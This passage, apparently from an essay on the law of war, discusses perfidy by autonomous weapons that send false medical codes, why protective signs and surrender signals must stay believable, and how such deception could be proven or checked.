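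It would be difficult to prove that the deception was deliberate. A government could claim that it was an accident of training, and an investigator would need the program and its design records to show otherwise. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and reviewers could check whether a system ever sends protected signals. Building drones that cannot send these signals would be even simpler.

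### Why the signs have to stay believable

The ban on perfidy protects people who use signs such as the red cross honestly. Suppose 20 real ambulances use a road each day, and a weapon's designers consider hitting one three times as bad as letting a disguised troop carrier through. Holding fire is then the better policy unless more than 60 disguised troop carriers use the road each day. If the designers consider the two mistakes equally bad, the limit is 20. An army would struggle to find that many crews willing to drive under a false red cross, but one software update could give a whole fleet of unmanned vehicles a false medical code overnight.

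The law would still protect real ambulances. But a classifier retrained on recent battles might learn that vehicles with medical codes usually attack, a cry-wolf effect that would probably put the deceiver's own ambulances among the first to be hit. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a related "compliance paradox", in which the more reliably a weapon obeys the law, the easier it is to exploit. If such tricks were lawful, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore protective signs. Price, who opposes widening the definition of perfidy, acknowledges the same danger.

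A person can see that an ambulance is carrying wounded men, but a program that receives only the ambulance's transmitted code needs a second source, such as a camera or a registry that the enemy can't alter. Such checks would make ambulances harder to fake, though they would take time and could fail to identify a real ambulance with a broken transmitter.

Surrender depends on the same kind of trust. A soldier who expects every white flag to hide an ambush will keep shooting, and an enemy who knows this has no reason to raise one. Price therefore says the rule has two purposes, to protect people whom soldiers may not attack and to keep messages between enemies believable enough that a war can end before one side destroys the other.
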